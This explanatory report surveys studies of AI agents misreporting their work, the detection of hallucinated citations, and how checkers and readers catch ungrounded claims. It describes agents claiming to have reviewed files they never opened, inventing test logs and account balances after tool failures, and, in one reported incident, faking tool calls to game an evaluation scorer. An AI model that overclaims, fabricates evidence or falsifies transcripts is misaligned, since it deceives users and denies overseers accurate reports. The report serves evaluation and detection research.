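| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

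A thorough model evidently does not always report its work honestly. Fable 5 touched every file more often than any other model, but when it missed some, it usually claimed to have covered them all. Grok-4.6 made explicit false claims far less often than the other models, but three quarters of its incomplete reviews still misled the reader.

The rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. They made the collections large and deeply nested partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Five demanding tasks can show that overclaiming is common under such conditions, but they can't give a rate for everyday work. The researchers keep the files private so that future models don't train on them, which means outsiders need permission to repeat the test exactly.

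A file counts as covered if the agent touched it, and a stricter rule would have found more overclaims. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8 per cent read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol read 57 per cent of the lines in the proofs and reported that it had read all 240 files, and it still counted as having full coverage.

The judge is a smaller concern. It did not determine which files an agent had touched, and when the researchers ran it eight times on each of the 774 incomplete reviews, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1 per cent of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed full coverage or had simply not mentioned coverage, so the combined figure of 80.4 per cent is more stable than the separate figures for each. However, the repeated runs tested only whether the judge was consistent, not whether it was correct.

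### Sharing the work among subagents

Several of these programs let an agent start subagents, which are other agents that each do part of the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested whether subagents help by running six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the other half.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
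|---|---|---|
| Runs that missed at least one file | 57.0% | 32.5% |
| Misleading reports among those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Smyth and colleagues emphasise the second row and conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. The third row, which follows from their counts, is more encouraging for someone choosing a set-up. With subagents, a user was about a third less likely to receive a misleading report, because more reviews were complete. But when a review was still incomplete, the user almost never learned of it, and the number of reports that disclosed a gap fell from 66 to 12.

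### Claims that a task succeeded

An agent can also carry out every step it describes and still be wrong about the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines false success as a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through, but the database contains no refund. False success only partly overlaps with overclaiming. If the booking system wrongly returned "refund complete", the agent's statement would be a false success, but nothing in the transcript would contradict it.

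Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from a public benchmark, with agents built on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. A program sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message and classified 616 as false successes, or 36 per cent of failures and about 6 per cent of all conversations. False successes made up 13 per cent of GPT-5.2's failures, the lowest share of any model, and 79 per cent of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview's, the highest. In its written reasoning, the Qwen agent tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

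This method could misclassify an agent that truthfully reports one completed action after failing at another. A manual check of 200 failures matched the program's classification in 91.5 per cent of cases, so such errors are probably too few to change the overall result.

False successes accounted for 45 to 48 per cent of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3 per cent in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani treats the link between independent checking and the lower rate as a hypothesis, because telecoms was the only service with such a check and differed from the others in many ways. A second test found false success in 75.8 per cent of failures where a coding agent had recorded an explicit verdict on its own work. That figure is historical, since it comes from GPT-4o, LLaMA-3 and other models of that period.

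Users of coding agents complain of similar behaviour. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) searched 16,586 user reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and confirmed 547 safety failures. In 86 of these, the agent claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had, and in 53 it made up supporting evidence such as a test log. The two groups can overlap.

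In one case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. The agent then reported that it had undone the change and that a comparison of the file versions found no differences, but the change was still there. People file reports when something goes wrong, so such reports are weak evidence of how often this happens. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting accounted for 22.58 per cent of the episodes where an agent departed from what the developer wanted.

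### When a tool returns nothing usable

None of the tools in OverclaimBench failed, but *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent calls the right tool correctly and gets nothing it can use. Each of its 1,024 questions asks for an exact value that only an internal system holds, such as a bank account balance. The accounts are fictional, so the model can't have learned the answer in training. The test software forces the model to call the tool and returns the same faulty result on every retry.

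Suppose a tool returns the status "ok" and the balance "#Zx!!". A judge model, which also receives a description of what the tool can do, assigns the answer one of four labels.

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Honest report | "The account service returned an unreadable value, so I cannot give you the balance." |
| Unfaithful refusal | "I am not able to access account balances." |
| Hedged answer | "The balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted." |
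| Fabrication | "The current balance is $4,182.30." |

The refusal is unfaithful because the tool is meant to look up balances and failed for another reason. Sethi and colleagues count both unfaithful refusals and fabrications as dishonest. They scored 688 of the questions. The other 336 fell outside the tool's stated purpose, so an agent could truthfully refuse on those grounds.

The main model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. When the prompt told it to base its answer on the tool's value, as a business's prompt might, 14.10 per cent of its answers were dishonest. The rate depended almost entirely on how the tool failed.

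| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error message from the server | 0.0% |
| An error message about a time-out | 0.0% |
| "ok", with the text cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "ok", with no data | 8.1% |
| "ok", without the field that holds the value | 14.0% |
| "ok", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "ok", with an unreadable value | 23.3% |
| "ok", with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

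The model honestly reported every error that the tool signalled. If the tool signalled success despite a problem, the model had to detect the problem itself, and it did worst when the output contained something other than a real value where the answer should have been.

The highest rates may make the problem sound worse than it is, because they also count repeated nonsense, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!", as fabrication. A customer would notice that at once, whereas an invented balance of "$4,182.30" looks normal. The published rates don't separate the two, and a program that reads the agent's answer may not detect either.

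Developers often build agents with ready-made frameworks, which come with their own prompts. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine frameworks and found that none tells the model what to do when a tool fails. They tested three of these prompts. CrewAI's, which most firmly demands a final answer, produced the highest rate, 24.67 per cent, although they tested it using a somewhat different procedure.

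### Making the agent state whether retrieval worked

The most effective remedy was a short instruction at the end of the prompt. It requires the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and it lists what counts as a failure, including empty results, redacted values and unreadable text. Dishonest answers fell from 97 to 6 of the 688 questions (14.10 to 0.87 per cent).

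Telling the model to verify the result without giving it a way to declare a failure helped less. Depending on the wording, 4.51 or 6.54 per cent of answers were still dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. This is plausible, but the more effective instruction also listed the kinds of failure, which may explain part of the gain.

The status line also lets ordinary software catch failures by searching for the word "FAILED". Over 99 per cent of the answers with that word were honest reports. Nearly half of the answers that left out the line were fabrications, so a missing line is a warning sign.

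The instruction helped less when added to the frameworks' own prompts. On the questions kept back for this test, dishonest answers fell from 28.29 to 6.09 per cent with CrewAI, from 13.41 to 3.56 per cent with LlamaIndex and from 12.06 to 5.81 per cent with smolagents. Three other models also fabricated answers after failed calls, but Sethi and colleagues did not try the status line on them. Every question in the benchmark has a faulty result, so the benchmark can't measure how often the line would make an agent reject good data. The judge came from the same family as the main model, and one person checked a sample of only 30 labels. An agent's developer can test the line with little effort, and should include some calls that succeed.

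### What the developers report

AI companies publish some results from their tests of new models in documents called system cards. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a test in which a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent for Fable 5 and 3.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. The figures are Anthropic's own, reported here second-hand, and the company has since released newer models.

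Fable 5 scored 4.6 per cent on summaries of failed sessions, but 75.5 per cent of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The results may differ because the two evaluations give the model different evidence. A failing test produces an error message, which the model can see as it writes. An unread file produces no message, so the model has to compare the list of files with the calls it made. Sethi and colleagues found the same pattern, with honest answers after an error message and frequent fabrication without one. If this explanation is right, a model with a low score for summaries of failed sessions may still not disclose that it left files unread.

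According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the unwanted behaviours in its coding traffic. They quote no rate from the card. The problem is not new for OpenAI. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published an investigation of truthfulness in a pre-release version of o3, a model now several generations old. Smyth and colleagues cite that investigation as evidence that models claim actions they never took.

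### Weighing the explanations

Training may reward reports that look finished. A grader who sees only the final report can't tell a complete review from a false claim of one, and may give a lower score to an agent that admits leaving 100 files unread. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing in a similar way. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

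Smyth and colleagues offer a second version of this argument, in which the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks were short enough that agents always did the work they reported, training never distinguished doing the work from saying it was done. Agents would start reporting work they had not done only later, on longer tasks. The remedy under the first version is to have graders inspect transcripts, and under the second it is to train on tasks long enough that an agent might stop early. The researchers did not test either version.

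OpenAI's remedy for o3 was to train models on impossible tasks and reward them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. Those reviews were long but possible to complete, so the result doesn't show that the remedy failed. It does suggest that training a model to admit it can't do a task may not teach it to admit that it didn't finish one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that addresses the second problem more directly, by training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts.

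Lost context is a weaker explanation for these results. An agent whose context has filled up might lose the record of what it opened. But all the files for the security audit total about 17,000 tokens, 3.5 per cent of the smallest context limit among the proprietary models. In one run of that task, Fable 5 touched 41 of the 100 files and said it had read the full source. Even the largest collection, the proofs, would fill only 76 per cent of the same limit. Smyth and colleagues can't rule out an effect on the four open-weight models, and lost context may matter in work that lasts for days.

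An agent may also pass on a subagent's claim without checking it. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5 that the model can do this. This can't be the main cause in OverclaimBench, because Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the three GPT-5.6 models did not use subagents in the main test, and between 59 and 96 per cent of their incomplete reviews were misleading. But it may explain why misleading reports became more common among incomplete reviews when the researchers required subagents, since the main agent would then have to notice gaps in a subagent's work.

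Silent gaps are the explanation with the best experimental support, because Sethi and colleagues kept the question and the prompt fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Their experiment shows a condition under which false reports appear, but not why a model fills the gap with a claim of success, so the result is compatible with the argument about rewards.

An agent's claim to have checked a file can be false even when the agent has read it. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off a single proof that contained a faulty step. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently because it recognised the argument. In some of these runs, it also reported that every step had a justification, although only the faulty step lacked one. A transcript would confirm that the agent had opened the file, so detecting this error requires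 comparing the report with the file itself.

### Comparing the report with the transcript

Suppose the agent in the procurement case makes four claims about its work in its final message. For each claim, a reader can look for the record that should exist if it is true.

| Claim | What the reader finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I reviewed all five files." | Text from four files and none from the meeting notes | Overclaim |
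| "I checked the price against the contract." | Pages 1 to 4 of the contract, with the pricing clause on page 6 | Overclaim |
| "I emailed the memo to the head of payroll with the trial report attached." | An email call without an attachment | Overclaim |
| "I saved the memo in the shared folder." | A save call that returned "ok", and an empty folder | False success |

A program can check the first claim by searching the tool results for text from each file, as Smyth and colleagues did. The same program would miss the error in the second claim, because some of the contract's text does appear in the results, so the search has to be for the pricing clause. For the third claim, the reader has to check what the agent put into the call, since the call exists and may well have succeeded. The transcript supports the fourth claim, so the reader has to check the folder to see that it is false. If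 the agent used subagents, the reader also needs their transcripts, or honest claims about their work will look false.

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea found errors of this kind when they tested three agents on office tasks. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe one case in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, in which an agent was booking flights through a web browser. It clicked the "Pay" button, and the tool's reply included an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent waited without taking one, then said it could see a message that the payment was complete. A later snapshot still contained the payment form. The agent clicked again, described a reservation page that appears nowhere in its tool results, and created two real calendar entries with a reservation number and a "confirmed" status.

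The calendar entries make this error worse, because anyone who checks the calendar will find the flights there. To catch the error, a reader has to look in the transcript for the step that should have confirmed the payment and notice that it is missing.

In another test, an agent emailed a new employee that the staff handbook was attached, but the call that sent the email included no attachment. The agent had noted in its earlier reasoning that it could not read the file and would be unable to attach it. A judge model caught the false claim by comparing the message with the call. Baek and colleagues, who had broken each task down into specific yes-or-no questions, say their judge could generally identify such cases, though they don't give a rate.

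Judges did much worse in Advani's test, where they read a whole conversation and decided whether the agent had completed the task. The best of five judge models scored 0.64 at separating false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success, even though false successes contain such messages. It seems safer to have a program extract the relevant tool calls and ask the judge about those, as OverclaimBench does with its list of untouched files.

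All of this assumes that the transcript is accurate. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which tests AI models, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The software that runs the tools should therefore keep the record somewhere the agent cannot write to.

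## How well can software and people detect ungrounded claims?

A transcript can expose a false claim about an agent's own work, but most ungrounded claims are about the outside world. Software can look for those by checking whether a cited work exists, comparing a claim with its source, or measuring the model's uncertainty as it generated the text. All three methods still require a person to examine what the software flags.

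A checker's recall is the share of ungrounded claims that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Its false-alarm rate is the share of grounded claims that it flags. Recall means little on its own, because a checker that flags everything has perfect recall.

### How a program checks whether a reference exists

Most reference checkers extract the details of a reference, look the work up in a database and compare the two records field by field. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, explain these steps for a checker on the website AtomGPT. A language model first separates the reference into title, authors, journal and year. The program then searches Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million papers, for the closest matches. It gives the title, authors and journal of each match a similarity score from 0 to 100 and combines them:

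score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

The program keeps the highest score. It labels a reference "verified" at 80 or more, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60. If it could not extract the authors or the journal, it uses the title's score in place of the missing score. These invented examples apply the formula.

| Reference | Title | Authors | Journal | Score | Label |
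|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented title, invented authors, real journal | 50 | 0 | 100 | 45 | Likely hallucinated |
| Real title, invented authors, wrong journal | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | Partial |
| Real title, invented authors, right journal | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75 | Partial |
| Real title, authors and journal not extracted | 100 | – | – | 100 | Verified |

Once the program finds an exact title, the score can't fall below 60, whoever the listed authors are.

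Neralla and colleagues tested the checker on 100 citations from accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers that GPTZero had confirmed by hand as hallucinated. It labelled 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified. They count the partial results as detections, which gives a recall of 94 per cent, but an editor who ignored the partial results would catch only 66 per cent. The test included no valid references, so it can't measure false alarms.

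Checking authors exposed these citations more often than checking titles did. The average title score was 62, although every citation was hallucinated. The program could extract authors from 47 of the citations labelled likely hallucinated, and 45 of those had an author score below 30. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in papers on computing education. Of the 30 hallucinated references it confirmed, 17 combined a real paper's title with at least some invented authors, so a search by title alone would have accepted them.

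### Five tools, 104 references and the base rate

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, also measured false alarms. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand and found problems in 33, such as a wrong title, the wrong authors or a DOI that leads nowhere. They then ran five tools on the same references.

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Precision in the test |
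|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

HalRef flagged 75 per cent of the sound references and 73 per cent of the problematic ones, so its flags did not help distinguish between them here. Its developer built it for papers in the ACL conference format, which may explain the result.

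About half of the other tools' flags were correct, but only because nearly a third of the references in the test were bad. Suppose an editor runs RefChecker on 1,000 references, of which 4 are bad, about the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv. If RefChecker performed as it did in the test, where it caught 32 of 33 bad references (97 per cent) and wrongly flagged 36 of 71 sound ones (50.7 per cent), it would probably catch all 4 bad references but also flag about 505 of the 996 sound ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, and the editor would need about 25 hours to check them at three minutes each. HalluCiteChecker would raise about 281 false alarms and find only two of the four bad references.

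These numbers are only an illustration. Three documents can't represent academic publishing, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one of them. With only 71 sound references, sampling error alone could put the number of false alarms between about 390 and 620. The 33 also include real works cited with wrong details, which may be easier or harder for a tool to detect than invented ones. But even a tool that flagged only 5 per cent of sound references would still raise about 50 false alarms for 4 true ones.

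### Why checkers flag sound references

Some false alarms begin when software extracts text from a PDF. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, examined 5,514 citations in 50 surveys of AI research and classified 939 of them, or 17 per cent, as "phantoms". By İlter's own breakdown, 737 of the 939 were real papers whose details the extraction had garbled, and only 48 resembled nothing in the databases. The 17 per cent therefore mostly measures the extraction software. The paper now has the title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

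The data a checker receives can also differ from the published reference. Denny and colleagues used records from ACM, a large computing society and publisher, to examine 828 references whose listed authors did not seem to match the cited paper. In 229 cases, the reference was correct in the published PDF but ACM's data had altered it, for example by changing "Chesñevar" to "Ches nevar".

No database is complete, so a missing record is weak evidence that a work doesn't exist. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) let models look up each reference and found that the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search came back empty. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate rose to 43 per cent, more than three times its rate without lookups.

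Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or when its details contradict a record. A person should look at the rest. If three databases each lack 10 per cent of real papers, and the gaps are unrelated, a checker that flags a reference missing from any of the three would flag 27 per cent of sound references, while one that requires all three to lack it would flag 0.1 per cent. Real gaps overlap, because an obscure journal may be missing from every database, so the benefit would be smaller in practice.

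### Language models as reference checkers

The HALLMARK benchmark contains 2,526 references, mostly real machine-learning papers and altered or invented entries based on them. Kim and colleagues asked twelve models to judge the references using only what they had learned in training. The last column of this selection is calculated from the other two, assuming that 2 per cent of references are bad.

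| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flags per bad reference found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup without a model | 21.8% | 4.3% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 39 |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 with lookups | 99.0% | 3.7% | 3 |

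In the last row, a program called bibtex-updater checks each reference using fixed rules and passes only the uncertain ones to the model. The design looks good, but Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark and regard its result as an upper limit.

Models that don't look references up also tend to mistake new papers for invented ones. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41 to 76 per cent on papers from 2024 and 2025, although the rates for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 barely changed. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, so an editor should test a checker with the exact prompt and the kind of references it will check.

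A checker's results on tidy data can be a poor guide to its performance on real manuscripts. *CiteAudit* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on standard database entries and on references from real manuscripts.

| Checker | Sound references flagged, database entries (of 3,586) | Sound references flagged, real manuscripts (of 2,889) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 1,379 |
| GPTZero | 623 | 1,358 |
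| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,364 | 756 |
| CiteAudit | 136 | 149 |

GPTZero caught about 72 per cent of the fake references in both the generated test and real use, so Yuan and colleagues argue that the test resembles real use. Their comparison leaves out genuine references, for which GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose from 17 to 47 per cent. CiteAudit is the researchers' own tool, so its low rates need independent testing.

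The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as a hallucinated reference. In *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, who built RefChecker, count only works that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong, and ignore differences in venue or year. Other tests add a middle category for ambiguous references, which models handle badly. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 labelled only 60 of 1,023 sound references as hallucinated, but 174 of 271 ambiguous ones. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on real works with wrong details as false alarms, bibtex-updater alone moved ahead of bibtex-updater combined with a model.

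### How a program checks whether a source supports a claim

A support checker splits a text into small claims, finds a relevant passage for each one and asks a model whether the passage supports the claim. In 2023, FActScore checked biographies this way against Wikipedia. In 2024, SAFE replaced Wikipedia with Google searches, and MiniCheck used small models trained to judge support.

Suppose the Tarnbrook memo says, "In a six-week trial at two clinics, Tarnbrook Rota reduced missed shifts."

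| Claim | What the trial report says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trial of Tarnbrook Rota lasted six weeks. | It gives start and end dates six weeks apart. | Supported |
| The trial took place at two clinics. | It names both clinics. | Supported |
| Tarnbrook Rota reduced missed shifts. | Missed shifts fell at one clinic, which had also hired two nurses that month. | Not supported |

The program then has to combine the verdicts. A majority vote would accept the sentence because two of its three claims pass. Rejecting a sentence if any claim fails would catch the problem, and is closer to the attribution test of Rashkin and colleagues.

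*CREDENCE* (2026) explains that splitting a claim helps because a model that judges the whole sentence at once may let two well-supported parts outweigh a contradicted one. In one example, about the degeneration of certain neurons, the checker reached the right verdict only after isolating the decisive part of the claim. Splitting helped most on a set of scientific claims, but the paper also found signs that splitting too finely adds noise.

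### Where support checks go wrong

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove the part that most needs checking. "Missed shifts fell because the clinics used Tarnbrook Rota" might become "Missed shifts fell at one clinic" and "The clinics used Tarnbrook Rota". The trial report supports both, but neither says that Tarnbrook Rota caused the fall. Splitting can also produce claims such as "It fell by a tenth", where the checker can't tell what "it" means.

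Obvious mistakes in splitting answers into claims seem fairly rare. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text. The sample was small, and the researchers were checking their own system.

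One remedy is to store each basic fact with its qualifiers, as *TriQua* (2026) does. For example, "missed shifts fell" could be stored with "at one clinic" and "in a month when it hired two nurses". However, a system that adds context can insert details that the source text doesn't contain.

A splitter can also produce claims that nobody needs to check, such as "2025 is a date", an example from *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). These trivial claims distort the average score. If a sentence has one false claim and the splitter adds three trivial true ones, the sentence's score rises from 0 to 75 per cent.

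The model that judges the claims may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. If both learned the same outdated fact, the judge may accept a claim that repeats it, even though the passage doesn't support it. *TriQua* uses judges from two different model families to reduce this risk. Suppose each judge misses 20 per cent of the unsupported claims. Both will miss only 4 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 20 per cent if their mistakes are the same. Two models trained on much the same web pages probably fall somewhere in between.

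Comparisons with human judgement give some idea of the error rate. In Wu and colleagues' 2024 medical test, GPT-4 agreed with the doctors 88 per cent of the time. If a judge were that accurate on both supported and unsupported claims, and 10 of a report's 100 claims lacked support, it would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 11 of the 90 supported claims. More than half of its flags would be wrong. Newer judges may well do better. But *TriQua*, for example, used models to assess its splitting and treats their verdicts as comparisons between methods, so its results don't show how often a person would agree.

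People also find partial support hard to judge, and a checker with only the labels "supported" and "unsupported" hides any disagreement among people. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, three people rated how well programs had split sentences into claims, and even on this task all three agreed in only 74 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the criterion.

### Measuring whether the model is unsure

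A model that invents a detail often gives a different one each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Semantic entropy expresses this variation as a number. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations. The software asks the same question several times, groups the answers that have the same meaning and calculates:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

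Here p is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over all groups. H is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as the answers spread over more meanings. Grouping by meaning prevents "£11.50 a month" and "eleven pounds fifty monthly" from counting as a disagreement.

Suppose someone puts each of these questions to a model ten times.

| Question | File supplied | Answers | H |
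|---|---|---|---|
| What does Tarnbrook Rota cost per user per month? | This year's contract | £11.50 ten times, in four wordings | 0 |
| How many clinics use it? | The contract, which gives no number | 300 four times, 150 three times, 500 twice, 1,000 once | 1.85 |
| What does it cost per user per month? | The January 2025 price list | £9 ten times | 0 |

The high value correctly marks the number of clinics as doubtful. But the outdated price gets the same score as the current one, because the model repeats it every time.

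The same idea can expose invented references. Neralla and colleagues describe a method by Agrawal and colleagues that treats it as a sign that a work doesn't exist when the same model gives inconsistent lists of its authors. For a long text, the software can split the answer into claims and turn each claim into a question. This works only if each claim makes sense on its own, and repeating the questions multiplies the computing required.

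A probe, such as the one Chen and colleagues trained on references, is a classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of error. It needs only one answer from the model. Researchers train it on activity recorded from examples they know to be right or wrong. It may fail on kinds of error that weren't in its training examples, as Chen and colleagues' probe did, and it requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

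Both methods can miss an error that the model learned thoroughly. If thousands of training pages name a minister who has since left office, the model may give that name in all ten answers, and the entropy will be zero. A probe may also miss the error, because a well-learned falsehood can produce much the same internal activity as a fact. Neither method compares the answer with a source, so both can pass a confident claim that no document supports.

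### How often readers open citations

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of the answers. The instructions didn't mention references. With every system, the students moved the mouse over fewer than 25 per cent of the references and clicked on fewer still. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. Even so, the students' average satisfaction score was above 4 out of 5 for most systems.

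This is a small study of undergraduates who used systems from July 2025. Mouse movements also don't show whether a student read a website's name without moving the cursor over the link. But the students had been told to assess accuracy, so people who want a quick answer may well check even less.

### Whether wrong citations still raise trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 adults chosen to represent the United States population. Participants rated AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some participants saw reference links with the answers and others did not. The links raised trust and willingness to share the answer, and broken or invented links raised both as much as valid ones did.

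*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also found that citations raised trust, and that one citation raised it as much as five. But participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. The two results may differ because readers can see that a random citation's title or address doesn't fit the answer without opening it, while an invented link can look right even though the page doesn't exist.

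People who compare answers also seem to reward irrelevant citations. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' preferences between answers from models with web search. Citations that supported their claims were associated with higher preference (a coefficient of 0.29), and irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.27). Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. These are correlations, and users may prefer an answer without believing it. But a company that trains models on such preferences could reward the number of citations more than their accuracy.

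Showing readers how confident the model is may not solve the problem. Li and Aral also coloured passages by how certain the model was, and this lowered trust whether the certainty was high or low. Readers evidently took the colours as a general warning, so an interface that displays semantic entropy could make readers doubt sound claims too.

### What expert reviewers miss

The 100 hallucinated citations in Neralla and colleagues' test had each passed three to five expert reviewers. Russinovich and colleagues report that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two likely hallucinated references. Reviewers mainly assess a paper's argument and methods, and Denny and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect them to check every reference. These failures show what ordinary review misses, but they don't measure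 how well experts verify references when asked to.

Careful verification takes a lot of work. Denny and colleagues began with 113,588 references and used software and manual screening to narrow them to 464 suspicious ones. They searched for each one by hand, and a second person checked any they couldn't find. Only 30 contained information they could prove was fabricated. Their definition was strict, so some of the other 434 may also have come from a model.

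The answer keys used to test checkers also contain mistakes. When Kim and colleagues audited one part of HALLMARK, they had to relabel 27 supposedly hallucinated papers as real. Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them, and the old labels would have counted those flags as correct detections. Because flagging a reference amounts to accusing a named author, an editor should ask the author for the source before rejecting a paper.

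### Which check suits which failure

The six faults in the procurement memo need different checks.

| Fault | Most suitable check | How it can slip through other checks |
|---|---|---|
| "More than 300 clinics" | Compare the claim with all five files | It has no reference to look up |
| The article by Hallam and Oduya | Search several databases for the title and authors, then have a person confirm the result | A model may accept it because the wording is plausible |
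| The one-hour response time on page 4 | Compare the claim with page 4, then with the rest of the contract | A lookup confirms that the contract exists |
| The 40 per cent saving | Have a person check who published the figure and whether anyone tested it | The brochure supports the sentence |
| The £9 price | Compare the dates of the price list and the contract | The price list supports it, and the model repeats it consistently |
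| "I reviewed all five files" | Search the transcript for text from each file | The files can't show whether the agent opened them |

Asking the model the same question several times also helps check the number of clinics, because the model has nothing to base that number on. It helps least with the saving and the price, which the model can copy from a file every time. Those two figures determine whether Tarnbrook Rota pays for itself, so the purchasing manager should check them by hand even if the software flags nothing.

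## How can a piece of work keep evidence apart from assumption?

Someone checking a finished memo has to work out where each claim came from. The writer can save them most of this work by recording each claim's source and status while writing.

### What US intelligence analysts have to disclose

Intelligence analysts write for readers who usually can't repeat their research, so their profession has formal rules about sources. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which proved badly wrong, prompted Congress to pass a 2004 law that requires evaluations of how analysts express uncertainty. According to the National Intelligence University, the estimate used terms for confidence without explaining them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, first put the law's requirement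 into a directive, ICD 203, in 2007.

ODNI's current *Analytic Standards* (2015) distinguishes underlying information from assumptions and judgments. It defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state the assumption and explain what would change if it were wrong.

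Analysts also describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as its age, motivation or possible bias. They express likelihood in fixed terms, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent. Confidence concerns the basis for a judgment, and ICD 203 forbids stating it in the same sentence as likelihood. An analyst could write that the clinics will probably save money, and then state in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the trial did not measure managers' time.

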